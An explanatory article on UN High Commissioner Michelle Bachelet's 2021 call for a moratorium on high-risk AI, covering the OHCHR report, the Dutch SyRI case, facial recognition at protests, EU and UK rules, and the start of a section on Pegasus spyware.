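# Michelle Bachelet's 2021 call for a moratorium on high-risk AI

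## Who is Michelle Bachelet, and how did she come to speak about AI?

In a press release on 15 September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on governments to impose a moratorium on the sale and use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that seriously endanger human rights, lasting until adequate safeguards exist. In the same release, which Scoop (2021) republished as *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action*, she called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with international human rights law.

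A moratorium, unlike a ban, is meant to end once certain conditions are met. Bachelet's call accompanied a report by her staff at the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021). Neither obliged any government to act. She could only argue in public from a body of law that most governments had already accepted, as she had done about digital technology since her first months as High Commissioner.

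Bachelet is a paediatrician by training. She became a human rights activist in Chile in the early 1970s. After General Augusto Pinochet seized power in 1973, his military regime imprisoned her and both her parents. Her father, an air force general, died in prison. Bachelet went into exile with her mother and returned in 1979 to finish her studies (United Nations, 2018). She became health minister in 2000 and defence minister in 2002, the first woman in either job, and was president from 2006 to 2010 and from 2014 to 2018. Between those terms she was the first head of UN Women, the UN body for gender equality. She was High Commissioner from 1 September 2018 to 31 August 2022. Chile nominated her for UN Secretary-General about three years later.

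When Bachelet arrived, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that she had "lived under the darkness of dictatorship" (UN News, *'Pioneering' former Chilean President Michelle Bachelet officially appointed*). Her concern with surveillance can be traced more directly to the office she inherited, OHCHR, than to that experience, because OHCHR was already working on the subject. It had published its first report on privacy in the digital age, about mass surveillance by governments, in 2014, and a second appeared in September 2018, the month she started, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. Ten days before she took over, the digital rights group Access Now (2018) wrote to congratulate her and mentioned its close work on digital issues with her predecessor and OHCHR staff.

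### What the office can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly created the post on 20 December 1993 in the resolution *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994). The High Commissioner makes recommendations to UN bodies, advises states on request, holds a dialogue with all governments and reports every year. She works under the authority of the Secretary-General and has to respect the sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction of states. Bodies made up of governments make the decisions. In 1993 these included the Commission on Human Rights, which was replaced in 2006 by the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states. The resolution does not allow a High Commissioner to order a state to change its laws, and it does not mention companies.

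The High Commissioner therefore relies on persuasion, with varying results. Broecker and Freedman (2022), in *The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights*, compare two cases. After Venezuela's government ignored a request for access, Bachelet's predecessor, Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, ordered an investigation from outside the country. OHCHR published its findings in 2017 and 2018, and in September 2018 the Council adopted its first resolution on Venezuela. OHCHR's reports on Kashmir, which Zeid began in 2018 and Bachelet continued in 2019, led to no action by the Council.

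A High Commissioner also depends on the governments she criticises. She needs their consent to visit, and in 2019 voluntary donations, which OHCHR solicits from governments, supplied $179 million, more than 60 per cent of its operating budget. The UN's regular budget supplied $106.6 million. Broecker and Freedman see this tension in Bachelet's record. China repeatedly refused her a visit to Xinjiang on terms she could accept. She voiced alarm about the reported abuses of Uighurs there, but did not order a remote investigation like the one Zeid had ordered for Venezuela. A recommendation to all states about a technology probably carries less risk of retaliation than a report on one named government, but it is also easier for any one government to ignore.

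The Council can also commission work from OHCHR, and the 2021 report began that way. In resolution 42/15, of September 2019, the Council asked the High Commissioner to hold an expert seminar on how AI might affect the right to privacy without proper safeguards, and then write a report for its forty-fifth session, in autumn 2020. OHCHR held the seminar online on 27 and 28 May 2020 and invited written submissions, receiving them from governments such as Germany's and groups such as Privacy International. It delivered the report a year late, to the forty-eighth session.

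Governments that ask for a report do not agree in advance to what it will contain. In 2016 the Council instructed OHCHR to compile a database of companies involved in Israeli settlements in the Occupied Palestinian Territories, but the United States objected strongly when OHCHR published the contents in 2020.

### The legal test

In 2021, Bachelet argued that some uses of AI break, or may well break, states' existing legal obligations. The central obligation is article 17 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with anyone's privacy.

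OHCHR treats "unlawful" and "arbitrary" interference separately. An interference is unlawful if no law permits it, and the law must specify in detail when the state may interfere. A lawful interference may still be arbitrary. To avoid that, the state must have a legitimate purpose, need the measure to achieve it, keep the intrusion proportionate to the benefit, and choose the least intrusive option available. Whatever its reasons, it may not impair the essence of the right. Lawyers usually shorten these requirements to "necessity and proportionality".

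OHCHR regards it as disproportionate for a welfare agency to require fingerprints or other biometric identification from everyone who claims a benefit if it offers them no alternative, even when parliament has authorised the requirement and it serves the legitimate purpose of preventing fraud. On the essence of the right to privacy, OHCHR cites *Schrems v. Data Protection Commissioner*, in which the EU's Court of Justice found that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications compromises the essence of respect for private life. On that reasoning, such a law is unlawful without any need to weigh its harms against its benefits.

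States also have to consider the combined effect of intrusions on privacy. Before a police force adds an AI surveillance tool, its government should assess how the tools already in use affect privacy together.

Much of this test depends on facts that a government may not have. Nobody can tell whether face matching is the least intrusive way to find a suspect without knowing how often the system errs and what an ordinary search would have achieved. A moratorium gives governments time to find out. The test does not settle who should bear the burden of waiting, and a police force that believes its system works will see that burden differently from the people whose faces it scans.

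Article 17 binds states, but private companies develop and sell many of the systems in question. For companies, Bachelet relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. The first of their three pillars is that states must protect people from abuses by companies. The Covenant already requires states to protect privacy against private parties as well as their own officials. The second is that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights in everything they do, including in their business relationships. The third is access to a remedy for people harmed by a company.

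A company meets its responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of identifying, preventing and mitigating harm to human rights. The process covers harm that the company causes or contributes to, as well as harm it is directly linked to. Direct links matter in technology, where a firm may sell an ordinary database to a police force that then misuses it. If a government demands personal data in breach of human rights standards, the company should use what leverage it has to resist or to limit the damage. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, so a company that disregards them breaks no law unless a state has written the duty into its legislation. Most of what Bachelet wanted from companies therefore required governments to act first.

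### Rights against ethics, 2018 and 2019

Bachelet took up the digital theme about ten weeks into the job, in a lecture on 14 November 2018. The University of Geneva's announcement, *Human rights in a new era* (2018), had described a talk on weakening multilateralism and eroding shared norms. But OHCHR published the speech, *Human Rights in a New Era* (2018), with the added title "The digital landscape of rights", and Bachelet said in its opening lines that the entire human rights community would have to grapple with that landscape. She may have emphasised the digital theme because the lecture was part of a Human Rights Week whose organisers, according to the Geneva Academy (2018), had chosen rights in the digital age as a focus.

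Three weeks later, Bachelet went further in *70th Anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (2018), writing that the Declaration already supplies the principles needed to govern AI because its precepts are basic enough to apply to every new dilemma. That is a large claim for a text from 1948, and her later arguments depend on it. If it is right, governments need no new set of values to deal with the new facts AI presents.

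She took the argument to the industry in April 2019. Stanford PACS's *The Future of Human-Centered AI* (2019), the programme of a conference at Stanford University on 16 April, lists her alongside Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president and chief legal officer. On the same visit to Silicon Valley, she met senior executives from companies including Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. On 24 April, after the visit, she urged states to regulate new technologies through a "smart mix" of measures, a phrase from the official commentary on the Guiding Principles that means a combination of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures.

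In her statement of 24 April, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted in *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights urges states to adopt "smart mix" of measures* (2019), Bachelet explained why she preferred human rights law to corporate ethics codes. She argued that governments worldwide have already endorsed the human rights framework, whereas ethics vary by country and culture, and that ethical commitments are easier to misuse or ignore. She also argued that if each company writes its own rules, companies gain too much power and the industry lacks the common rules it needs. She held companies and governments jointly responsible for working out the policies with civil society.

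On 17 October 2019 she gave the keynote at a public event in New York whose title asked whether human rights could make a difference in the digital age. She also joined a panel with Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook. The organisers included Amnesty International and the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, whose *Human Rights in the Digital Age* records the event. Their view of voluntary initiatives was harsher than anything in her April statement. They said such schemes rested on "malleable conceptions of ethics" and relied on technical fixes promoted by the firms the schemes were supposed to restrain.

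In remarks to the press, apparently from the same month and carried by the Utah news outlet KSL, she returned to the point about variation. She said that companies take their problems to their ethics offices, but that ethics differ around the world and "we need to have a common response". She was more tentative about regulation than in April, presenting it as a question that many people were asking.

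The argument is strong as a case for a common vocabulary. An ethics board in California has no standing to tell a ministry in another country what fairness requires, but critics can point to a treaty that the ministry's own government has ratified. The claim that ethics are easier to ignore is weaker, because governments ignore human rights law too, often with few consequences, as the Kashmir reports suggest. Reasonable people also disagree about what is "proportionate", much as they disagree about what is "fair". Human rights law does have courts and treaty bodies that have spent decades deciding such disputes, and few company codes have anything comparable.

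By November 2019 Bachelet was describing particular harms from AI. Opening a UN forum on business and human rights on 25 November, she acknowledged that more and more companies recognised their responsibility to respect human rights (*Opening Statement by Michelle Bachelet, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights*, 2019). *Governments need to step up action for human rights in business activities* (2019) contains another passage of the speech, about AI systems already used in welfare, criminal justice, health insurance and banking. She said that in several cases these systems were deepening inequality through unintended biases. She also said that a digital process was no "human rights-free zone", and that developers should build in safeguards from the start and maintain them for as long as a system is in use. In these remarks she wanted safeguards alongside deployment. In 2020 she first proposed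 stopping deployment until safeguards were in place, when she asked for a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful protests.

### The B-Tech project

During the California visit, Bachelet had also announced a project to help technology companies apply human rights principles in their everyday work. OHCHR launched it that summer as the Business and Human Rights in Technology Project, or B-Tech, and on 6 August invited comments on a draft plan (OHCHR, 2019). The final version, OHCHR's *UN Human Rights Business & Human Rights in Technology scoping paper* (2019), came out in November, with the stated aim of finding "principled and pragmatic ways" to prevent and address harm from digital technology.

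B-Tech's task is to interpret the Guiding Principles for technology companies. The principles are general enough to cover a mine or a garment factory, so a software company has to work out what they require when it has millions of users it will never meet and customers who may use its products in ways it did not foresee. The project's main product under Bachelet was a series of "foundational papers", including one on the state's duty to protect. By November 2021 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had collected the series in *OHCHR B-Tech Project releases guidance on implementing the UN Guiding Principles* (2021), which describes the intended readers as leaders in the technology sector, investors, civil society and governments. Bachelet met with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce before the project started, so those meetings are not evidence that the firms took part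 in it.

B-Tech is in some tension with her case against self-regulation, since a company can ignore its guidance just as it can ignore an ethics code. But companies did not write the Guiding Principles, so they cannot revise them when they become inconvenient, and a legislature can turn them into binding law.

Governments did show interest in the work. In July 2021, in resolution 47/23, the Human Rights Council asked for a report on how the Guiding Principles apply in practice to technology companies. OHCHR drew on B-Tech in writing the report for the Council's mid-2022 session, during Bachelet's last summer in office. When she asked states to halt the sale and use of high-risk AI systems in September 2021, OHCHR was still developing B-Tech's guidance on how companies should respond to AI's impact on human rights.

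## What did the 2021 report argue, and what did Bachelet ask for?

The 2021 report is a sixteen-page legal and policy analysis. OHCHR based it on court rulings, earlier UN reports, academic studies, journalism and written submissions, and ran no experiments or surveys. Governments on the Human Rights Council had already accepted much of its premise. In resolution 42/15, adopted without a vote in 2019, they recognised that AI can pose "serious risks" to privacy, particularly when used to identify, track, profile or score people. They called for regulation or "other appropriate mechanisms" to reduce those risks, but did not mention a halt.

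The expert seminar took place on time, but a lack of money delayed the report. In September 2020 the UN Secretariat told the Council, in *Effects of artificial intelligence, including profiling, automated decision-making and machine-learning technologies* (2020), that financial constraints had kept the High Commissioner from preparing it. In May 2021 OHCHR postponed it again, until the UN's finances permitted. Submissions were still coming in that June, when Global Partners Digital published *GPD responds to call for input on OHCHR report* (2021). In the finished report, OHCHR gave another reason for missing the deadline, a wish to include the most recent information. The delay did let OHCHR cite the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act and a July 2021 article on medical AI tools that had failed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

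### How AI threatens privacy

OHCHR noted that AI has no generally accepted definition and chose a broad one that covers technologies that let computers complement or replace specific tasks people would otherwise perform, such as making decisions. This includes machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, and can also include fairly simple scoring programs.

The report first argues that AI systems typically need large data sets, often about people, which gives companies and governments a reason to collect and keep more data. Data brokers merge and resell personal information with little public scrutiny. Combining several anonymous data sets may make it possible to identify the people in them. Stored data can later be used for purposes nobody foresaw when it was collected, and old mistakes in it can affect new decisions.

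With enough data, an analyst can also infer things that people never disclosed. OHCHR gave mundane examples, such as how many residents of a neighbourhood are likely to attend a certain place of worship and roughly when they get up. It also gave more intimate ones, such as a person's mental and physical condition. These inferences are only probabilities, yet agencies and companies act on them, sometimes with no human involved.

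Some of the inferences will be wrong, and the number of mistakes grows with the number of people assessed. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a caseworker with 200 files makes two mistakes, while a system that screens five million people makes 50,000. OHCHR added that unrealistic expectations lead organisations to deploy tools that cannot do the job. The article on the pandemic described an analysis that found none of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its risks fit for clinical use. Where the data reflect past discrimination, the errors also affect some groups more than others.

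The people affected may never find out why an AI system made a particular decision. OHCHR attributed this partly to the systems' complexity and partly to deliberate secrecy by governments and companies. Machine learning can also find patterns that are hard or impossible to explain. The difference between secrecy and complexity matters for policy because a government can end its own secrecy by publishing documents, but it may need new research to explain a model.

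OHCHR argues that AI spreads outdated information and prejudice across far more decisions than clerks with paper files could, and makes these faults harder for the people affected to discover.

### The four sectors

OHCHR then looked at four areas where these systems were already in use. One area covered policing, national security, criminal justice and border control, where forecasting tools use arrest records, travel records and social media posts to predict where crime will happen or who will reoffend. These predictions can lead to a search or an arrest, but OHCHR argued that a prediction should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion. If police have watched one minority disproportionately, their records will contain more entries about its members, and a tool trained on those records may send officers back to the same streets. OHCHR also included face and emotion recognition in this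 area.

Public agencies use AI to decide who is entitled to welfare and which families childcare services should visit. They usually rely on private companies for the expertise, which can give those companies access to data about much of the population.

Employers use similar tools to hire, monitor, promote and dismiss workers. During the pandemic this monitoring extended into people's homes, and some company health schemes collected more medical data. OHCHR was sceptical about consent at work, because people who need a job may have to give up privacy to get it. The fourth area was online content, which platforms use AI to rank and remove. This requires constant profiling, and a handful of companies now hold profiles of billions of people. Some recommendation systems had suggested perpetrators of violence to their victims as potential friends.

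The evidence varies in quality. The friend suggestions actually happened, but the main hiring example, an algorithm that learns from past data to prefer white, middle-aged men, is hypothetical. OHCHR also did not estimate how common any of these harms are or compare them with the mistakes human officials make in the same jobs.

### The Dutch welfare case

The best-documented example is Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the Dutch government used to detect benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to link their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. After a processing agency replaced names with pseudonyms,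 a risk model assigned points for certain indicators. Legislators gave the example of someone who has several lock-up garages and registers multiple vehicles in a short time. A score above a fixed cut-off produced a potential hit. Analysts at a government inspectorate then reviewed the decrypted data and decided whether to issue a "risk report", which marked the person as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years, and the government had no duty to tell the person about it.

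Civil society groups sued in 2018, and a trade union joined them. The court applied article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, whose test closely resembles OHCHR's. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life and that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The judges did not decide whether the law was clear enough to authorise the interference, because the government lost on another ground.

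The government won on the question of need. The Hague District Court accepted the government's uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court held that the state did not have to establish beforehand that the system was effective. OHCHR's test appears stricter on this point, because it requires states to determine carefully whether a measure can achieve its objective.

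The government lost on proportionality. It had kept the risk model and its indicators secret because, it argued, citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check how SyRI worked, including the government's assurance that it was a simple decision tree. They worked on the assumption that it did not use deep learning, a form of machine learning, though the law would have allowed it. They could not see how someone could contest a risk report under these conditions. They also found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that the law excluded, and noted that no independent body reviewed a whole project before it began. The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but it left in place agencies' general power to exchange data and refused to order the government to disclose the risk models.

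OHCHR described the case more strongly than the judgment supports. It wrote that SyRI targeted low-income and minority neighbourhoods, "leading to de facto discrimination". The court confirmed that the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, but it found only a risk of bias, which outsiders could not check. OHCHR cited a UN news release, apparently a statement by Philip Alston, then UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, who had supported the claimants in court. Scoop republished the statement as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020).

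The judges objected to SyRI "in its current form". A redesigned system with published indicators and independent review might have passed, so the case illustrates the moratorium better than the ban. The Dutch government had already launched five projects under the law before the court stopped SyRI. Bachelet wanted to act earlier, through a moratorium that would have required the safeguards first.

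### The moratorium and the ban

OHCHR proposed that legal requirements become stricter as the risk to human rights rises. It said states should write rules for particular sectors and require human supervision wherever a system is likely to harm people's rights. The strictest measures were the moratorium on high-risk systems and the ban. Its examples of what to ban were government social scoring, in which the state rates individuals, and systems that sort people into groups on prohibited discriminatory grounds.

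The moratorium covers systems that safeguards might make lawful. A fraud detector, for example, may become lawful once outsiders can inspect it. The ban covers systems that no safeguard could fix, such as one designed to treat people worse because of their ethnicity. A system under moratorium may still end up banned, because OHCHR also wanted states to prohibit uses that fail the necessity and proportionality test, and a government may discover only during the moratorium that a system fails it.

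Bachelet wanted the halt to allow time to assess and address risks. UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) quotes Tim Engelhardt, an OHCHR human rights officer, calling the situation "dire" at the report's launch. He said that the office did not foresee a solution in the coming year. Peggy Hicks, an OHCHR director, stressed that the concern was "the reality today" and not future risks. OHCHR acknowledged that AI can do a great deal of good, but it did not discuss what patients or benefit claimants would lose if a useful system were delayed.

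The proposed moratorium covered the sale and use of high-risk AI. Neither Bachelet nor OHCHR asked for a pause in AI research or in training more capable models. OHCHR did want human rights due diligence and independent oversight to begin during development. It also asked governments and companies to fund more research on ways to explain AI-based decisions.

### The safeguards

OHCHR did not define "adequate safeguards", but its other recommendations suggest what it meant. It called data protection law an "essential prerequisite" and wanted independent authorities with the powers and funding to enforce it. Legislators could limit what companies and agencies may infer about people, and give individuals the right to a meaningful explanation and to object to fully automated decisions. Consumer protection agencies, anti-discrimination bodies and dedicated AI regulators would share oversight.

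OHCHR asked companies and governments to carry out human rights due diligence throughout an AI system's life, consult the people it may affect and publish the results. It wanted them to abandon a use of AI if they found no meaningful way to mitigate its harm. It also asked them to tell people when a computer had made or helped to make a decision about them, and to allow outside audits. States would keep registers of the AI tools used for the most sensitive purposes. OHCHR also called for effective remedies for people whose rights a system had violated, including complaint procedures within companies.

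SyRI would have failed several of these requirements, notably those on notice, auditing and independent review. Governments could adopt some without a new AI law, because they also buy AI systems. OHCHR recommended that they demand information from suppliers about accuracy and risks, and avoid systems that could do material harm if nobody can meaningfully audit them.

### High risk, serious risk and the headlines

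The call exists in several versions, which differ in what they would stop and for how long.

| Text | What would stop | Which systems | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHCHR, paragraph 45 | Use | "Potentially high-risk technology" | States have ensured that its use cannot violate human rights |
| OHCHR, recommendation 59(c) | Sale and use | Systems that carry "a high risk" for human rights | Adequate safeguards are in place |
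| Press release in Scoop, opening sentence | Sale and use | Systems that pose "a serious risk" to human rights | Adequate safeguards are in place |
| Press release in Scoop, Bachelet's own words | Use | "Potentially high risk technology" | Not stated |

Neither document defines "high risk" or "serious risk". The word "potentially" matters in practice because it includes systems that nobody has yet assessed. If a government halted only systems known to carry a high risk, people would remain exposed to unassessed systems until the government had assessed them.

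The conditions for ending the halt differ even more. Read literally, the moratorium in paragraph 45 would never end, because hardly any technology could meet its standard. A police force can misuse even an ordinary database. Recommendation 59(c) is more workable, and it is the better guide to what OHCHR wanted because it is the formal request to states. It also covers sales, so it applies to countries that restrict a system at home while their companies export it.

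News organisations often failed to make clear that the call covered only some AI systems. Even UN News, the UN's own service, opened its story by describing a moratorium on "artificial intelligence (AI) systems", without qualification, and so did NHPR's *The U.N. Warns That AI Can Pose A Threat To Human Rights* (2021). Computer Weekly's headline, *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*, also implied a halt to AI in general, although the line below it specified the limit. DW's headline, *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021), was more accurate.

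Some other news reports misstated the kind of measure Bachelet had requested. *Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech* (Thorbecke, 2021) described the moratorium correctly, but its headline called it a ban that would last until safeguards existed. CyberScoop's *UN calls for human rights safeguards on artificial intelligence* called it a "global moratorium", although OHCHR had asked each state to impose its own and had not proposed a treaty. The Associated Press's *UN urges moratorium on use of AI threatening human rights* (Keaten and O'Brien) kept the moratorium's limit and described the ban separately, with social scoring as an example.

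### What the proposal left open

OHCHR named priority sectors but gave no closed list of systems, so a government that wanted to follow recommendation 59(c) would first have to decide which systems it covered. The sectors were law enforcement, national security, criminal justice, social protection, employment, health care, education and finance. They matched the report's analysis only loosely. OHCHR had not examined health care, education or finance in detail, and acknowledged in its conclusions that all three deserved further study. It had examined online content but did not name it as a priority. Risk also varies within a sector, since a hospital may use one program to book appointments and another to diagnose cancer.

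OHCHR argued that AI is too varied for uniform rules. It called its report a "snapshot" of a changing field and relied on regulation by sector and human rights due diligence to identify the dangerous uses. This is reasonable for an office that advises countries with very different laws and institutions, and a fixed list of dangerous uses would soon have needed revision. But without one, a government can conclude that its own system is not high-risk.

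OHCHR did not say who should decide when safeguards were adequate to end a moratorium. It was more specific about remote biometric recognition, where the responsible authorities would have to show that they met certain conditions. For other high-risk systems, it recommended independent and impartial oversight by some combination of regulators, courts and parliaments, but did not give any of them the power to end a moratorium.

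SyRI shows why that omission matters. Each agency in a project judged for itself whether its data were necessary. The members of the steering group that advised the minister represented bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and the group's advice was not binding. The Hague District Court did not accept this as a substitute for independent review. A moratorium would have the same weakness if a government could lift it based only on assurances from the agencies waiting to use the system.

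## How did the same reasoning apply to facial recognition and spyware?

In June 2020, fifteen months before her general call, Bachelet asked for a moratorium on the use of facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until states had met certain conditions. She did so in an OHCHR report on new technologies and peaceful protests, which the Human Rights Council had requested two years earlier. A month before the report, George Floyd had died in Minneapolis while a police officer knelt on his neck, and people in thousands of cities had since protested, according to UN News' *Digital tools being used to track people as never before*.

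Facial recognition software converts an image of a face into a digital "template", compares it with the templates in a database and estimates how likely two templates are to belong to the same person. The operator chooses how high that likelihood must be before the system reports a match. Live systems do this within moments of filming, so police can identify people who are still in the crowd. Large crowds used to give protesters some anonymity, and OHCHR argued that automatic identification takes it away.

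OHCHR made two recommendations about this. The first has no end date: states should never use facial recognition to identify people who are taking part peacefully in an assembly. The second is the moratorium, which covers any use of the technology at peaceful assemblies. It would last at least until the responsible authorities could demonstrate that they complied with privacy and data protection standards, and that the technology had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. States would also have to put five safeguards in place:

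- human rights due diligence before deployment and for as long as the tool is in use;
- independent and impartial oversight, possibly with a rule that an independent body must approve each use in advance;
- strict privacy laws on collecting, keeping and analysing personal data, including facial templates;
- openness about the technology, including public consultation and information on suppliers and accuracy;
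- due diligence by any private supplier, with data protection and non-discrimination built into the design.

Together, the recommendations would let police use facial recognition to look for a violent suspect at a march once the moratorium ended, but would never let them compile a list of the marchers. OHCHR had doubts even about the first use, noting that others had questioned whether facial recognition at a peaceful protest could ever be necessary and proportionate.

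A reporter at the launch asked whether the moratorium also applied in places such as subways. Peggy Hicks of OHCHR replied that it covered only protests, because protests were the report's subject. She added that the same standards applied everywhere and that a wider moratorium would be consistent with them (OHCHR, 2020).

### From protests to all public spaces

In recommendation 59(d) of its 2021 report, OHCHR called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, meaning technology that identifies people at a distance by their face, gait, voice or another bodily feature. This extends the 2020 moratorium to more places and more kinds of data. It can be lifted under the same conditions as the 2020 moratorium, including all five safeguards. It does not cover unlocking a phone with one's own face.

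The recommendation mentions only use. But OHCHR gave real-time facial recognition as its example of "potentially high-risk technology", so the general moratorium in 59(c) would presumably stop its sale too.

OHCHR had a more basic objection to emotion recognition, software meant to infer what people feel from their facial expressions. It said the idea "lacks a solid scientific basis". Researchers have found only a weak link between expressions and emotions, and expressions vary across cultures and situations. Police might still use such software to choose whom to stop or to judge whether a suspect is lying. OHCHR warned that this could undermine the rights to privacy, liberty and a fair trial, but it did not list emotion recognition among its examples of what to ban. Its own legal test seems to require a ban, at least for police work, since a measure that cannot achieve its purpose cannot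 be necessary for it.

### Why accuracy matters, and why it is not enough

Face matching often works very well, and OHCHR acknowledged "remarkable accuracy gains" in 2020. Even so, most of a system's alerts can be wrong when it looks for a few people in a large crowd. In a hypothetical case, cameras scan 50,000 people, 20 of whom are on a police watchlist. If the system detects 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 50 false ones.

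It will correctly flag about 18 wanted people and miss two. It will also flag about 50 of the other 49,980 people, so only about one in four of the roughly 68 alerts will be right. The system wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the people who are not wanted, but there are so many of them that the false alerts outnumber the correct ones. Police can raise the match threshold to reduce false alerts, but they will then usually miss more wanted people.

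An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 10,000 people in the same invented crowd belong to a minority with a false match rate of 0.3 per cent, while the rate for everyone else is 0.05 per cent. There are still about 50 false alerts, but 30 of them involve members of the minority, who make up only a fifth of the crowd. Hicks said in 2020 that women and people of colour ran a substantially greater risk of misidentification. This is why the moratorium's conditions include discriminatory effects separately from accuracy.

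Better software could remove both problems, but not the objection about tracking. It might strengthen that objection, because a system that never errs is better at recording who attended a protest, visited a clinic or met a journalist. The cameras would still have scanned 49,980 people the police had no reason to look for. Mona Rishmawi, who headed OHCHR's rule of law branch, said at the 2020 launch that constant surveillance treats public places almost like a crime scene.

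OHCHR also argued that people who expect the police to identify them may stay away from protests. Most of its evidence for this chilling effect concerns surveillance of communications. Its 2022 privacy report cited a survey in which 25 per cent of those who had heard of Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance said they had changed how they used some technology platforms. In another study, between 34 and 61 per cent of writers, depending on the country, said they had avoided certain topics or considered doing so for fear of surveillance. Both findings rely on self-reports, and neither measures how many protesters cameras deter, so although the effect is plausible, its size is uncertain.

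### The case for police use

Police want facial recognition because it finds people whom officers would otherwise walk past. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a pilot with fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21 per cent. Supporters also point out that an officer makes the final decision, which should prevent some false alerts from leading to wrongful stops.

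The arrests are a real benefit, and a moratorium would have delayed them. The crime figures are weaker evidence because they compare one area with itself a year earlier, so any fall could be due to extra policing or a wider drop in crime rather than the cameras. The Home Office also did not give the number of faces scanned or false alerts alongside the arrests, so nobody can work out what the public gave up in return.

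The same announcement illustrates the proportionality problem. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were apparently correct matches that led to no arrest. Better accuracy would not prevent intrusions like these, though some people will think the stops well worth making.

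OHCHR accepts that catching offenders is a legitimate aim, but argues that this alone does not make it necessary and proportionate to scan everyone who passes. In 2022 it called general monitoring of public spaces "almost invariably disproportionate". It noted that most studies of ordinary surveillance cameras had found at most modest reductions in some crimes, such as vehicle crime, and generally no effect on violent crime. Those studies are weak evidence about live face matching, which can lead police directly to a named suspect.

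Once the safeguards exist, OHCHR would allow biometric recognition in public spaces, at limited places and times, to prevent or investigate serious crimes or serious threats to public safety. A search for a rape suspect could qualify, but whether the Croydon pilot as a whole would have qualified depends on who was on the watchlist and how often the cameras ran.

### Limits in the EU, expansion in Britain

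The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer to recommendation 59(d). Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass its own law allowing such uses, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one beforehand.

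The prohibition has no end date, so it is not a moratorium, and its exceptions include much of what police say they need. It does not cover identification from recorded footage, which the Act treats as a high-risk use with separate rules. A police force can therefore film a protest and identify people later if it meets those rules, whereas under the recommendations in OHCHR's protest report it could never identify peaceful participants. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but not in policing.

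The European Commission had proposed restrictions on real-time identification five months before Bachelet's 2021 report, and OHCHR cited the proposal among the efforts it welcomed.

Britain has expanded police use of facial recognition and plans to legislate afterwards. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans available to police in England and Wales. It consulted on a legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026, and in November it announced its conclusions in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). It intends to create an independent oversight body that would enforce standards and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office also promised independent tests for bias and a law requiring police to use facial recognition only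 when they believe wanted people could be in the area.

Several of these plans resemble the safeguards on OHCHR's list, but police keep using the cameras while ministers write the rules, whereas a moratorium would suspend their use until the rules were in place. Civil liberties groups call the technology "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans but has similar concerns. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he wrote that live facial recognition conflicts directly with fundamental rights and that practice differs between forces. He asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured, who would decide whether a given use was effective and acceptable, and whether the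 new body would have enough resources. In mid-November 2026 he was still waiting for the government to put its bill before Parliament.

The concern about protests has also stayed on the UN's agenda. In June 2026, Gina Romero, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, presented a report to the Human Rights Council on the chilling effects of digital surveillance (Ghosh, 2026, *On the State's Radar*).

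### Pegasus and the call for a pause

In July 2021 Forbidden Stories, a consortium of investigative journalists, published revelations about Pegasus with support from Amnesty International. Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, and it secretly gives the operator access to everything on the phone, including messages, photos and location. The operator can also switch on the camera and microphone.

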